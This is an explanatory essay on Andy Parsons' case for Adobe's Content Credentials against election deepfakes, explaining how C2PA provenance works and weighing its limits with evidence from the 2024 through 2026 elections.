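# Andy Parsons on AI deepfakes and the 2024 elections

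## Andy Parsons, Adobe and how Content Credentials work

Andy Parsons runs Adobe's work on content authenticity, which covers tools for checking where a picture, video or recording came from. Before and during the 2024 elections, he argued in public and to the US Senate that voters needed such tools because of deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. He proposed provenance as the remedy, meaning a record of where a piece of media came from and how it was changed. Adobe and its partners store that record in a format called Content Credentials, which attaches signed information to the media file. Viewers can open it by clicking a small "CR" icon. Much of his argument about elections depends on what happens to Content Credentials when people edit, copy and post a file.

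### Parsons, the CAI and C2PA

Parsons came to Adobe from start-ups. He founded Workframe, a project-management platform for commercial architecture, and co-founded the digital-health company Happify, according to *Andy Parsons*, a speaker's biography from the Washington technology think tank ITIF. In *Welcome Andy Parsons*, he said his first job at Adobe was head of engineering for the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI). He was its senior director during the 2024 campaigns. A 2026 biography from NAB Show, the American broadcasters' trade fair, lists his current title as Global Head of Content Authenticity.

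Parsons spoke about elections on Adobe's behalf. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Parsons, 2023), his written statement to senators on 8 November 2023, he uses "we" for the company throughout. He also mentions that people had made over three billion images in eight months with Firefly, Adobe's own image generator. Adobe was therefore selling a tool for making synthetic images while promoting a way to label them. This gave it a commercial reason to prefer a remedy that doesn't restrict making them, though that doesn't make the remedy wrong.

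Two organisations are behind Content Credentials. Adobe co-founded the first, the CAI, in 2019. In *Content Credentials & the C2PA*, a set of slides for the web standards body W3C, Parsons and Rosenthol (2024) date its start to a meeting of 50 organisations in San Jose. A white paper followed in 2020, with contributors including Microsoft, the BBC and the human rights group Witness. In 2021 Adobe and others set up the second organisation, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), under the Linux Foundation to turn the idea into a technical standard any company could use.

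C2PA writes the standard, and the CAI, which Adobe leads, recruits companies and newsrooms to use it. Parsons put CAI membership at more than 2,000 in November 2023, and NAB Show now puts it at more than 6,000, though joining is a much smaller step than releasing a camera or an app that writes credentials. In a white paper, C2PA (2025) explains that it defines how software should create and check credentials and leaves others to implement the rules. Adobe also has a role in C2PA. CEPIC's *Andy Parsons*, a conference biography from May 2026, lists him as a member of C2PA's steering committee.

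### One photograph, from the rally to the voter

Suppose a campaign photographer uses a camera that supports the standard to photograph a candidate at a rally. Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (C2PA, 2026) gives a very similar example. When the shutter closes, the camera writes a handful of statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. These can include the camera's details, its location and a thumbnail of the image, and one assertion holds a hash.

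A hash is a short string of bits that software computes from a file. SHA-256, one of the methods C2PA allows, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, while a change to a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as the first. The hash therefore ties the statements to this exact photograph. (The camera stores the credential inside the picture file, so it leaves those bytes out of the calculation. Otherwise writing the credential would spoil the hash.)

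Next the camera lists all the assertions, with a hash for each, and signs the list. A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are very large, mathematically linked numbers. The camera keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the list since. The public key comes in a certificate from an authority that may or may not be on the checking software's list of trusted issuers. Web browsers decide which sites to trust in much the same way.

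This makes a chain in which the assertion contains the photograph's hash, the list contains the assertion's hash, and the signature covers the list. A forger who alters the photograph can compute a new hash and write it into the assertion, but then the assertion no longer matches the list. If he corrects the list too, the signature fails, and he can't make a new one in the camera's name without its private key.

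Back at headquarters, a staff member opens the picture in Photoshop, crops it and uses an AI tool to remove clutter behind the candidate. Parsons gave the senators a similar example of a candidate shaking hands with voters, with the background tidied up by AI. He argued that labeling such a picture only as "AI" would mislead people, because the candidate really was there, and that viewers should be able to see what had changed.

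When someone edits a picture, the editing program checks the credential already in the file and records the result. It then adds a second credential, which lists the edits, refers to the first credential by its hash, and contains a hash of the new picture and a new signature. The first credential stays in the file, according to C2PA's guidance for developers. A later editor may delete individual statements from it, such as the location, but has to declare the deletion in the new credential.

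A viewer's software can test only the newest credential against the picture, because the file no longer contains the version that the older one describes. The viewer therefore relies on the editing program to have checked the older credential properly. C2PA made checking these older credentials mandatory only with version 2.1, in September 2024, when most of the election year was over.

When the picture reaches a voter, a browser or app that reads credentials finds the newest one, checks the signature and the certificate, and checks each assertion against the signed list. It then recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the recorded one. If everything matches, she can click the icon to read who or what made the picture and whether generative AI played a part. But her browser or app may well not read credentials. Adobe had a public website, Verify, where people could inspect a file,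 but it released its Chrome extension, as a free beta, only on 8 October 2024, four weeks before the US vote (Adobe, 2024).

Even from a perfect result, she learns less than Parsons' statement to the Senate suggests. He wrote that provenance would "let people know who created it, signed it". Two months later, in version 2.0, C2PA removed people and organisations from the core standard, and the signer is now a piece of hardware or software. Parsons presented the change in August 2024, on a slide that he and Rosenthol headed "The How not the Who", which noted that a separate working group had taken over questions of identity. The file can still include a photographer's name, but C2PA treats information typed in by a person as something the signer does not vouch for. For the rally photograph, a valid signature shows that a particular device or program produced this record and that the file still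 matches it. The check cannot show whether the picture is fair to the candidate, or was even taken at the rally the caption names. C2PA's own principles rule out judging whether a record is "good" or "bad".

### A changed pixel and a missing credential

If someone repaints a placard in the crowd, or changes just one pixel, and leaves the old credential in the file without signing a new one, the picture's hash will no longer match the one in the credential. The software must then reject the credential. This is what Parsons meant when he called credentials "tamper evident", and the current specification supports him on this point.

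The failed check does not show whether the change was malicious, though. Saving the photograph at a lower resolution breaks the match just as painting in a new placard does, because the hash fits only one exact file. The public is also less certain to notice than Parsons suggested when he told the senators that "the tampering will be evident so the public will know to be skeptical". Under C2PA's rules, software should not display information from a credential that has failed, and if it does, it must add a warning. An app that simply shows no icon on a still photograph also seems to comply. The rules are stricter for video, where the software must tell the viewer that some of the content does not match.

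A forger who understands the system has little reason to break a credential's signature, because removing the whole credential is easier and triggers no warning. The provenance record is metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't capture it. Some platforms also strip metadata from whatever their users upload. The picture then appears without an icon, and a voter can't tell whether it ever had a credential.

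Many genuine pictures also lacked credentials in 2024, so a missing credential did not show whether a picture was fake. Parsons described the system as opt-in and defended that choice on privacy grounds, since some people have good reason to stay anonymous or fear reprisals. However, according to a news report by anoni.net, *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), Adobe's own programs now add C2PA labels automatically after certain generative edits, and users cannot turn the labels off. The New York Times has told its freelance photographers to avoid the new Photoshop for now, because its AI features can leave a photograph's metadata identifying it as AI-generated.

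### Recovering a lost credential

Parsons had an answer to the stripping problem. In an early 2024 interview, Futurum Group's *Generative AI Spurs Adobe's Investment In Digital Content Transparency*, he described Content Credentials as a combination of signed metadata, fingerprints and watermarks, and said the system would likely need all three to be effective. He called the signed metadata, the part the rally photograph has carried so far, "a must have". Fingerprints and watermarks are used to find the metadata again after someone has removed it.

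A watermark is a signal hidden in the image, sound or video itself, too faint for people to notice. Suppose the campaign's software hid an identifying number in the rally photograph and stored a copy of the credential online. If a supporter posts a screenshot of the photograph, the metadata is lost, but the number may survive in the pixels. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API*, a guide for developers, explains how to recover the credential using Adobe's own watermark, TrustMark. Software extracts the number from the picture and uses it to look up the stored copy. Parsons told Futurum that it was "early days" for watermarking and that the marks were still fairly easy to remove.

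A fingerprint is a code that software computes from the content, much as it computes a hash, except that similar pictures give similar codes. Because the code isn't hidden in the picture, a forger can't remove it. After the screenshot, a program can compute the code again and search a database for the nearest match. Parsons quoted his colleague John Collomosse, of Adobe Research, as saying that Adobe kept an authoritative copy of the record in its cloud from the moment of signing and matched stray copies of the image back to it.

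A fingerprint is less precise than an exact hash. It tolerates small changes, so two different pictures can share one, and in older guidance C2PA warned of attacks that exploit such collisions. A doctored copy of the rally photograph might well lead back to the genuine one's credential. That helps the voter if her software shows her the original next to the copy, which fits the purpose Parsons described, going "back to the source to see what really happened". It would mislead her if the software presented the recovered credential as a description of the doctored picture. C2PA therefore forbids using a fingerprint or watermark in place of the exact hash. The screenshot will still fail the exact comparison, and somebody has to look at the two pictures and judge.

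Recovery also requires that someone stored the credential beforehand and that the viewer's software looks for it. The current specification requires the exact hash in every new picture's credential but makes fingerprints and watermarks optional, so a given file may not have all "three layers". Adobe calls the full combination "durable" credentials. In October 2024, it announced a free web app to apply them, with a public beta planned for early 2025, after the American election.

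Parsons told Futurum Group that the biggest issue was getting everyone to adopt Content Credentials. "I'm not convinced the issue here is tech," he said. For the rally photograph to reach a voter with its history intact, the camera, the editing program, the platform and the voter's own software all have to support the standard, or a recovery service has to make up for the one that doesn't. His interviewer counted national elections in over 40 countries in 2024. More than four billion people would choose their leaders that year, according to the Munich accord, the voluntary pledge on election deepfakes that Adobe and other technology companies announced that February.

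## Why Parsons argued for provenance in the 2024 elections

Parsons made his fullest case for provenance in his statement to the Senate, a year before the American vote. In broad terms, he argued that deepfakes lead people to believe lies and, eventually, to stop believing true things as well. Detection software makes too many mistakes and catches fakes too late, and a plain "AI" label gives voters too little information. He concluded that honest people need a way to prove where their media came from, and everyone else needs to learn to be wary of media without such proof.

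### Believing lies and doubting the truth

Parsons gave the senators two examples of deception, neither from an election: a video in which President Zelensky seemed to order Ukrainian troops to surrender, and a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that moved markets. He also described a slower harm, in which people who know that convincing fakes exist are at risk of "no longer believing the truth". A politician can then dismiss a genuine recording by calling it a fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

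In April 2024, Parsons told Quartz (2024) that his team expected "some impact from AI in this election" but not the end of civilization and democracy. He said the problem would get worse over time "without proper check marks in place", and that democracy itself is under threat once people begin to doubt everything. He seems to have feared this doubt, and the years after 2024, more than any single fake that autumn.

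Adobe published two surveys to back up the concern. For its *Future of Trust Study*, Adobe (2024) and the research firm Advanis surveyed about 6,000 adults in March.

| Country | Respondents | Believe misinformation and harmful deepfakes will affect future elections | Find it increasingly hard to verify online content | Would ban candidates from using generative AI in promotional content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
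| US | 2,012 | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| UK | 2,002 | 78% | 76% | 83% |
| France | 1,043 | 67% | 73% | 78% |
| Germany | 1,020 | 70% | 70% | 72% |

Adobe (2024) surveyed 2,002 American adults in August for a second study, released in September. This time, 94% were concerned that misinformation would affect the election. Of the respondents, 44% said they had been misled by election misinformation, or had believed it, in the past three months, and 74% said they had doubted photos or videos on reputable news sites. Jace Johnson, Adobe's vice president for public policy, warned that "we're approaching a breaking point", a much stronger forecast than Parsons' "some impact".

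These surveys measure worry. They don't measure how many people a deepfake fooled, or whether anyone voted differently as a result. The 44% figure comes closest, but that question covered all election misinformation, with or without AI, and it missed anyone who believed a falsehood and never found out. Both samples were also opt-in, meaning respondents volunteered for surveys rather than being picked at random, so the percentages may not hold for voters in general.

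After the vote, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan looked for actual harm in every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that content similar to each of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a Photoshop expert.

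Many hoaxers didn't use AI. Someone cut the word "not" out of a speech by the Indian opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. In the US campaign, the News Literacy Project found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated ones. Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation is that people mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already think, so a more polished fake wins few new believers. For the same reason, the two reject the idea that better tools will make matters worse.

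One objection to Kapoor and Narayanan's point about cost is that a hoaxer can now afford hundreds of attempts. The man who cloned Joe Biden's voice for the New Hampshire robocall said he needed only $1 and 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that he still has to get people to watch or listen, and AI doesn't make distribution any cheaper. The end of the campaign fits their view fairly well. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the campaign's biggest false stories, about pet-eating and hurricane relief. But another researcher in the article thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan animosity.

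Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, agree that the worst predictions didn't come true, but they think it's too early to say AI misinformation isn't a problem. Their team at New York University spent months building an archive of AI use in political communications and found 71 examples. Research assistants had to scroll through political ads on Meta and Google looking for a small grey line that read "digitally created", because the ads' downloadable data didn't include the label. Political consultants sent in very few examples. The low count could mean that deepfakes were rare, or that the researchers could find only a small share of them.

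Parsons' forecast of "some impact" in 2024 still holds, though a forecast that vague is hard to get wrong. The studies provide much less evidence about his fear of general doubt. Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly set the liar's dividend aside as a separate and real danger, and a count of fakes wouldn't measure it.

### Did it get worse after 2024?

During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that the election was cancelled and that she was withdrawing. It urged her supporters not to vote, but she won. Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, reports that Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the UK's Electoral Commission, expects a similar video in Britain to "move a significant amount of votes". Connolly's win neither supports nor refutes his prediction, because she could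 have lost votes to the video and still won.

The US midterms of November 2026 were a larger test. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified 33 political ads made or enhanced with AI. By early September the project had found 164, with just under $80 million spent on them. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put final spending at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle.

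That multiple is less dramatic than it sounds. The starting point was only $50,000, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The $187 million is also under 2% of the more than $10 billion in total campaign advertising that Dale Leal (2026) reports in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*.

Many of these ads were probably not the kind of deepfake Parsons had warned about, either. The Wesleyan count includes any ad that AI helped make, and *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or even advertise it, because hiding it carries legal and reputational risks. Still, 69% of the ads in Wesleyan's September count had no AI disclaimer, so viewers had to notice the use of AI for themselves.

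James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Citizens for Sanity posted six ads mocking him with AI-generated content. PolitiFact reports that in one of them, a lifelike Talarico appears to say that Jesus was "a radical feminist". His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, also ran an ad with a synthetic Talarico. Talarico won, and Javaid (2026) states her conclusion in her title, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

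However, the result is limited evidence of whether the ads worked. Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the AI ads, and Republicans lost up and down the ballot. In a year that bad for the party, its candidates could have lost whether or not the ads helped them a little. Parsons was right that there would be more of this material, but nobody has yet shown that it changes many votes.

Parsons also leaves out one harm. In Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026), the epistemologist Cailin O'Connor says that people who watch a politician do something bad may feel worse about him even if they know the footage is synthetic. Provenance can do little about that, since these viewers already know the footage isn't real. However, Nate Persily of Stanford tells Walker that the main danger is people dismissing real material as fake, which is close to what Parsons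 told the senators.

Doubt is sometimes justified, though. The deepfake expert Hany Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). If he is anywhere near right, voters have good reason to doubt much of what they see online, but they lack a way to tell which content to doubt.

### The case against detection

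Detection means examining the media itself, usually with software, to judge whether it is fake. Parsons told the senators that detection was "not the answer" because detectors misclassify too much for the public to rely on them. He added that they tend to work after the fact, when millions of people have already seen the lie and believed it. "You can't retract lies at scale," he wrote. His statement gave no error rates, so his claim about misclassification needs checking against results from other sources.

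Britain's Electoral Commission piloted an AI system during local elections in May 2026. The system analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of those to be "really quite misleading" and referred them to the social media companies or the police. Ball doesn't report how many misleading posts the system missed.

So about 93% of the flags led to no referral, though this isn't a true error rate because some of those posts may have been harmless deepfakes. If the Commission had shown every flag directly to voters as a warning, most of the warnings would have been about posts that its own staff didn't find seriously misleading, and Parsons' objection would apply. But the Commission gave the flags to its staff, who had a manageable one post in every 20,000 to review. Keeping the number that low requires a very selective system, since a detector that wrongly flagged just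 1% of genuine posts would have produced some 30,000 false alarms.

Voters checking a video on their own are worse off. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. Specialised detectors may do much better than these general-purpose tools. But chatbots are what many voters have available, and one in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, according to a survey that Xinhua cites. For the general public, Parsons' complaint about errors still looks fair in 2026.

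How late a warning arrives depends partly on how fast the system runs. The Electoral Commission wants to warn candidates within three hours of a post's appearance because, as Rangarajan put it, "that's the sort of time for it to go viral". This is still only a target. A candidate who hears about a fake within three hours can deny it the same day. Connolly, for example, could have told her supporters that the election was still on. Some of them would have seen the video by then, and Parsons is right that a denial doesn't reach everyone who saw the original, but a late warning still helps if polling day is a week away.

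Detection is also worth keeping because a detector can examine a file whose maker wants to hide its origin, a point his statement doesn't mention. Provenance depends on someone having recorded the origin, and a person faking a candidate's withdrawal is unlikely to provide that record. By April 2024 Parsons sounded less dismissive of other methods. He told Quartz that no countermeasure was "a silver bullet" and that the problem would need a variety of technologies, along with government, civil society and media literacy education.

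### The retouched handshake

Parsons bases his objection to a bare "AI" label on the handshake picture, whose background was tidied with AI. He called the picture "still authentic for the purposes for which it is being shown". If a second candidate who had never met any voters used AI to generate the whole scene, the same label would be accurate on both pictures. Voters who took it to mean "fake" would wrongly reject the real picture, and voters who had learned to ignore it would believe the generated one.

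Parsons expected AI labels to become less useful, since most content would soon contain some AI-generated pixels and almost all of it would have passed through AI-assisted editing tools. If nearly everything carried a label, the label would not help people distinguish an edited photograph from a generated image. A provenance record could, because the photograph's record would begin with a camera and list the later edit, while the other image's record would begin with an image generator.

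The phrase about purposes is the weak point, because the candidate chooses the purpose. Suppose the distracting background was a row of empty chairs. Removing them hardly matters if she posts the picture to show that she met voters, but the same edit is a lie if her caption boasts of a packed hall. The record can show a voter that someone removed part of the background, but the voter has to open it, ideally compare the original, and then decide whether the change was fair, which is a lot to ask of someone scrolling past a photograph. Parsons wanted to leave that decision with the voter.

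Some experimental evidence supports his worry about labels. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants added AI disclaimers to a mixture of real and fake videos, and voters distrusted the videos with disclaimers significantly more, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. If that holds for the real videos alone, labels make voters distrust honest footage, as Parsons feared. The New York Times' warning to its freelancers about Photoshop reflects the same worry.

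Voters seem to want the label anyway. In Adobe's March survey, 76% of Americans said it was important to know whether content was made with AI, and 78% would have barred candidates from using generative AI in their promotional material, which might well rule out the handshake picture too. By June 2026, more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media in political advertising, most commonly requiring a clear notice on deepfakes, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. A law limited to deepfakes avoids part of Parsons' objection because it wouldn't cover a tidied background, which doesn't make anyone seem to do something they didn't do.

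Paxton's ad against Talarico is a harder case for both labels and provenance. It shows Talarico at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis, and a notice that AI generated "certain video content", as Dale Leal describes it, appears only at the 20-second mark. The words come from remarks Talarico did make, but Walker found that the ad changed some of the wording and dropped some of the context. Viewers may conclude that he said none of it if they trust the notice, or all of it if they ignore it. A full edit history would record how the video was made but not what Talarico had said before, so a voter would still need the original recordings or a journalist who has watched them.

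### Doubting whatever is unsigned

Finally, Parsons argued for teaching people that they can't trust everything they see, and then telling them about the tools for checking it. He predicted that they would then expect important news to come with provenance "before they believe it", and that if it didn't, "they will know to be skeptical". He called this the state "we must achieve".

This is in tension with his defence of credentials as optional, which he based on some people's need for anonymity. He wrote that the level of transparency would affect how much readers trust the content, but he didn't say what should happen when people who leave credentials off are telling the truth and are trusted less for it.

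An example with invented numbers shows how much the rule depends on adoption. Suppose a voter sees 1,000 important videos, of which 50 are fake, and none of the fakes has a credential. If 10% of the genuine videos have one, 905 videos are unsigned and 5.5% of those are fake. The overall rate is 5%, so she learns almost nothing from a missing credential. If 95% of the genuine videos have one, about half of the unsigned videos are fake, so doubting them is sensible, though the other half are real.

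Real footage without a signature will come disproportionately from people with old phones and people with something to fear, such as an election worker who films her boss altering a tally. The signature no longer has to name her, but she would still need a device that supports the standard, and details such as the time and place of filming could identify her.

Parsons compared credentials to nutrition labels. Shoppers are right to be suspicious of a packet with no label because the law requires manufacturers to print one. If labels were optional, there would be much less reason for suspicion. This may be why his statement also asked Congress to consider requiring campaigns to use credentials. Campaigns have no need for anonymity, and if every official video carried a signature, a voter could reasonably distrust an unsigned clip presented as the work of the candidate's own team.

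The rule works much less well for material that a campaign would never release. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume that content is fake until somebody proves otherwise. She described this as a problem, but Parsons wanted something close to it. A candidate recorded on a guest's phone at a private dinner would benefit from that assumption, because he could truthfully say that the recording has no credential.

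## What Content Credentials can and cannot do against political deepfakes

During the 2024 campaign, Parsons said that the transparency of Content Credentials "can help dispel doubt, particularly during breaking news and election cycles" (Shibu, *This Is How to Separate Fact From AI Fiction During Election Season*). He also said that widespread adoption by social media platforms would "establish a chain of trust".

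Parsons himself qualified both claims. He told Quartz that the CR icon doesn't mean something is good, true or false, only that more information about its origin is available. He also said it was "fairly easy to train an AI to defeat watermarks", though he thought a watermark and a credential together were much stronger. He had already named adoption as the biggest obstacle and said that no countermeasure was a silver bullet. *Adobe's Andy Parsons discusses efforts to combat disinformation* (Watson, 2024) reports that, three weeks before the American vote, he said Adobe wanted to help good actors prove that their work was authentic and wasn't trying to catch bad ones. Credentials could therefore dispel doubt about where a file came from, but they don't help a voter judge whether the candidate in a genuine video is lying.

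His Senate statement, a year earlier, was less careful. Parsons called the signed information "indelibly part of the content" and said it travels with the content "wherever it goes", but later in the same document he warned that "a platform might strip the metadata away" and asked Congress to prevent this. Information that can be stripped away isn't indelible, although watermarks and fingerprints can sometimes recover it.

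Microsoft co-founded C2PA, but its report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that one of the recovery methods, fingerprinting, can't support high-confidence checks and should be left to investigators working by hand. The report favors the pairing Parsons recommended to Quartz, a signed record plus a watermark that leads back to it.

### A cloned voice and an unmarked video

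Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The C2PA standard covers audio files, but a phone call delivers only sound, so there was no metadata to read and nowhere to show a Content Credentials icon. Even if the White House had signed every genuine recording of Biden, it would not have helped the people who answered. A watermark from the voice-cloning tool might have helped investigators, if it survived the phone line.

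The day before the primary, the state's attorney general told voters to disregard the message. Unlike credentials, that warning could reach people before they voted.

A fake video file can carry Content Credentials, but the person making it can choose a tool that doesn't add them. OpenAI's Sora video app attached credentials to its clips when it was released in 2025. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that a version for software developers added neither credentials nor a visible logo. Meta is on C2PA's steering committee, but in March 2026 the publication Indicator found that Meta's image and video generator at meta.ai did not seem to add credentials either. Meta marks its images with a different kind of metadata. IPTC, the standards body for news media, reports that Instagram recognised this metadata on some images but that LinkedIn, TikTok and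 YouTube did not.

A voter who came across such a fake would probably have seen no icon or label, just as with a genuine clip from an ordinary phone. This is consistent with what Parsons told Watson, since he had given up on catching the forger, but it means the voter needs some other way to find out whether a clip is fake.

The person shown in a fake can sometimes rebut it. Trump reposted fake images of Taylor Swift in August 2024, and Amateur Photographer (2024) reports that she endorsed Kamala Harris partly to counter AI-driven rumours that she was backing him. She posted the endorsement on her own Instagram account, which her followers already knew was hers. For someone that famous, posting from a known account gives people much of the assurance about the source that a signature would.

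### The crowd at Harris's rally

The same month, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Harris at Detroit's airport was made with AI and that nobody had been there. This is a nearly pure case of the liar's dividend, and it supports Parsons' argument better than any deepfake does.

Voters saw the picture and Trump's accusation but had no credential to settle the matter. A campaign staff member had taken the photograph on a phone, and phones were the big gap in adoption. Parsons told Watson two months later that most of the camera industry was on board but that one smartphone maker was "notably absent". If the phone had signed the picture, a doubtful voter could have opened a record showing that a camera captured it and when, as long as the platform had kept the record.

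How much that would have changed depends partly on who signs the picture and when. Ingo Boltz, who worked on the Carter Center's election observation mission in Venezuela, argues in the Electoral Integrity Project's *Content Credentialed Media in Election Observation Missions* that if an observer group signs its pictures afterwards, the signature will convince only people who already trust the group and so didn't need it. A signature that the device makes at the moment of capture is better evidence because it doesn't rest on the group's word. With that kind of signature on the Detroit picture, a Trump supporter would have had to trust the phone's maker instead of the Harris campaign, which is a lot easier.

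But news photographers and people in the crowd had also published pictures and videos of the same scene from other angles. Anyone who dismissed all of those would probably have dismissed a signature too. The credential would have been most useful for an event with a single witness.

Credentials could even have made the accusation more believable. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. An opponent could have opened the Detroit photograph in an AI editor, changed a patch of sky and reposted it with a valid record of AI editing. A voter who saw only the words "edited with AI" might have taken them as proof that Trump was right. The Microsoft report therefore recommends showing people which parts of a picture were edited.

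News organisations tried signing election pictures in 2024. The German Marshall Fund (2024), a Washington policy institute, announced a trial two days before Mexico's election on 2 June and called it the first use of the technology in a global elections context. Its partners were the Canadian broadcaster CBC and a Mexican photo agency, Obturador. In what the Fund called a "limited test", CBC used software from Truepic to check and sign pictures that other people had taken. Obturador's photographers trained on Microsoft's tools, and the agency planned to send signed pictures to its 28,000 weekly viewers and to other local outlets. CBC went on to sign images from the Canadian, Indian and US elections, and the Fund later published the collection as an online archive.

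The trial showed that newsrooms could sign election pictures during a real campaign. The Fund's announcements don't report how many viewers opened a credential or whether credentials made anyone more likely to believe a picture. Boltz's objection also applies to CBC's part of the trial, because a broadcaster that signs someone else's photograph can vouch only for what happened after the picture arrived. CBC seems to have accepted this limit. In Armstrong (2025), a set of CBC slides, the stated benefit of signing incoming pictures is to establish the broadcaster's custody of them. According to the slides, keeping the metadata from being stripped along the way "remains a challenge".

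### A signed picture on a social platform

Microsoft and Adobe had worked on a credentials tool for campaigns, so a campaign could have signed a rally photograph in October 2024 and posted it widely. Whether voters saw the credential would have depended on where they found the photograph. Boltz reports that Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube stripped the metadata on upload, so the photograph would have appeared there without its credential. LinkedIn and TikTok kept the credential and displayed it in a limited way. WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal permanently removed it when someone forwarded the photograph. The campaign's own website could keep it, but the icon would appear only if someone added code to the page.

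When The Phoblographer, a photography site, asked Parsons about the stripping of Content Credentials, he pointed to Adobe's Chrome extension and its Inspect website, which can help recover lost credentials. The Phoblographer's writer remarked that in practice readers would often find no credentials, and could authenticate little on the New York Times' website.

Platforms were still removing Content Credentials a year after the election. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a signed Sora video to eight platforms, and all eight removed the credential. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, a label reading "Altered or synthetic content" that didn't mention AI and appeared in a description they had to click to open. LinkedIn and TikTok had said in 2024 that they would use credentials to label AI-generated video.

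The same month, Indicator published the results of posting 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled only 169 of the posts, about a third. Parsons conceded to Indicator that "display on platforms is inconsistent", and said many platforms read the data but sometimes kept it for internal use. He expected display to increase in the coming months. In Indicator's second test, in March 2026, four of the five platforms improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

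The platforms probably do worse with the campaign's photograph than they did in these audits. The audits counted "AI" labels on AI-generated content, but a platform that uses credentials only to place those labels shows nothing on a picture straight from a camera, so the voter doesn't see the history that Parsons wanted her to judge for herself.

A seat on C2PA's steering committee has not guaranteed good results either. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok joined the committee in July. Meta was already a member when Instagram finished last in Indicator's test. So far, the "chain of trust" has tended to break at the platform, which is the one link that neither the campaign nor the voter controls.

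The British government is trying to work around the platforms. On 6 October 2026 it announced a trial of a few weeks in which it would attach credentials to some of its online content. According to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, anyone can use a free tool such as Adobe's Inspect to check who made an item, whether someone edited it or used AI, and whether it came from an official channel. The last check is difficult because the core standard no longer covers the identity of organisations. Checking software may recognise additional certificates, but Quinn (2025), of IPTC, notes that each developer decides whether to do so.

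Journalists and fact-checkers may well use such a tool, but most people who see a government video while scrolling through a feed won't. A copy that reaches them through a messaging app may also have lost its credential.

### Valid credentials on misleading pictures

Even a valid credential may not be trustworthy. Photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, so checking software should have stopped trusting it. Months later, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that Adobe's Inspect still reported the signature as valid. Another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns.

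A voter using Inspect would therefore have seen a valid camera signature on an AI-generated picture. That is worse than seeing no credential, because the signature would have given her a reason to believe the picture was real.

Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location attached to a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without invalidating its signature. The hash did not cover the location, which the standard allows so that people can remove private details later. The researchers could also replace a picture's trusted timestamp undetected. A picture of an empty hall taken hours before a rally could therefore appear to have been taken during it. The signature would still expose a change to the pixels, so Parsons' description of credentials as "tamper evident" is accurate for the picture but not for everything displayed beside it.

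Some genuine records also stop passing verification over time. A picture from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. The same problem could affect the German Marshall Fund's archive.

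They conclude that nobody should rely on the standard yet for journalism or legal evidence, but most of the faults they describe look repairable. They say version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, and C2PA could also require software to check for revoked certificates.

A false caption is much harder to fix. A campaign could photograph a thin crowd at a rival's event with a properly working camera, wait until the hall had filled, and post the picture with the caption "nobody came". Every statement in the credential would be true. Someone who opened the credential and knew when the speech began might notice that the photo was taken earlier.

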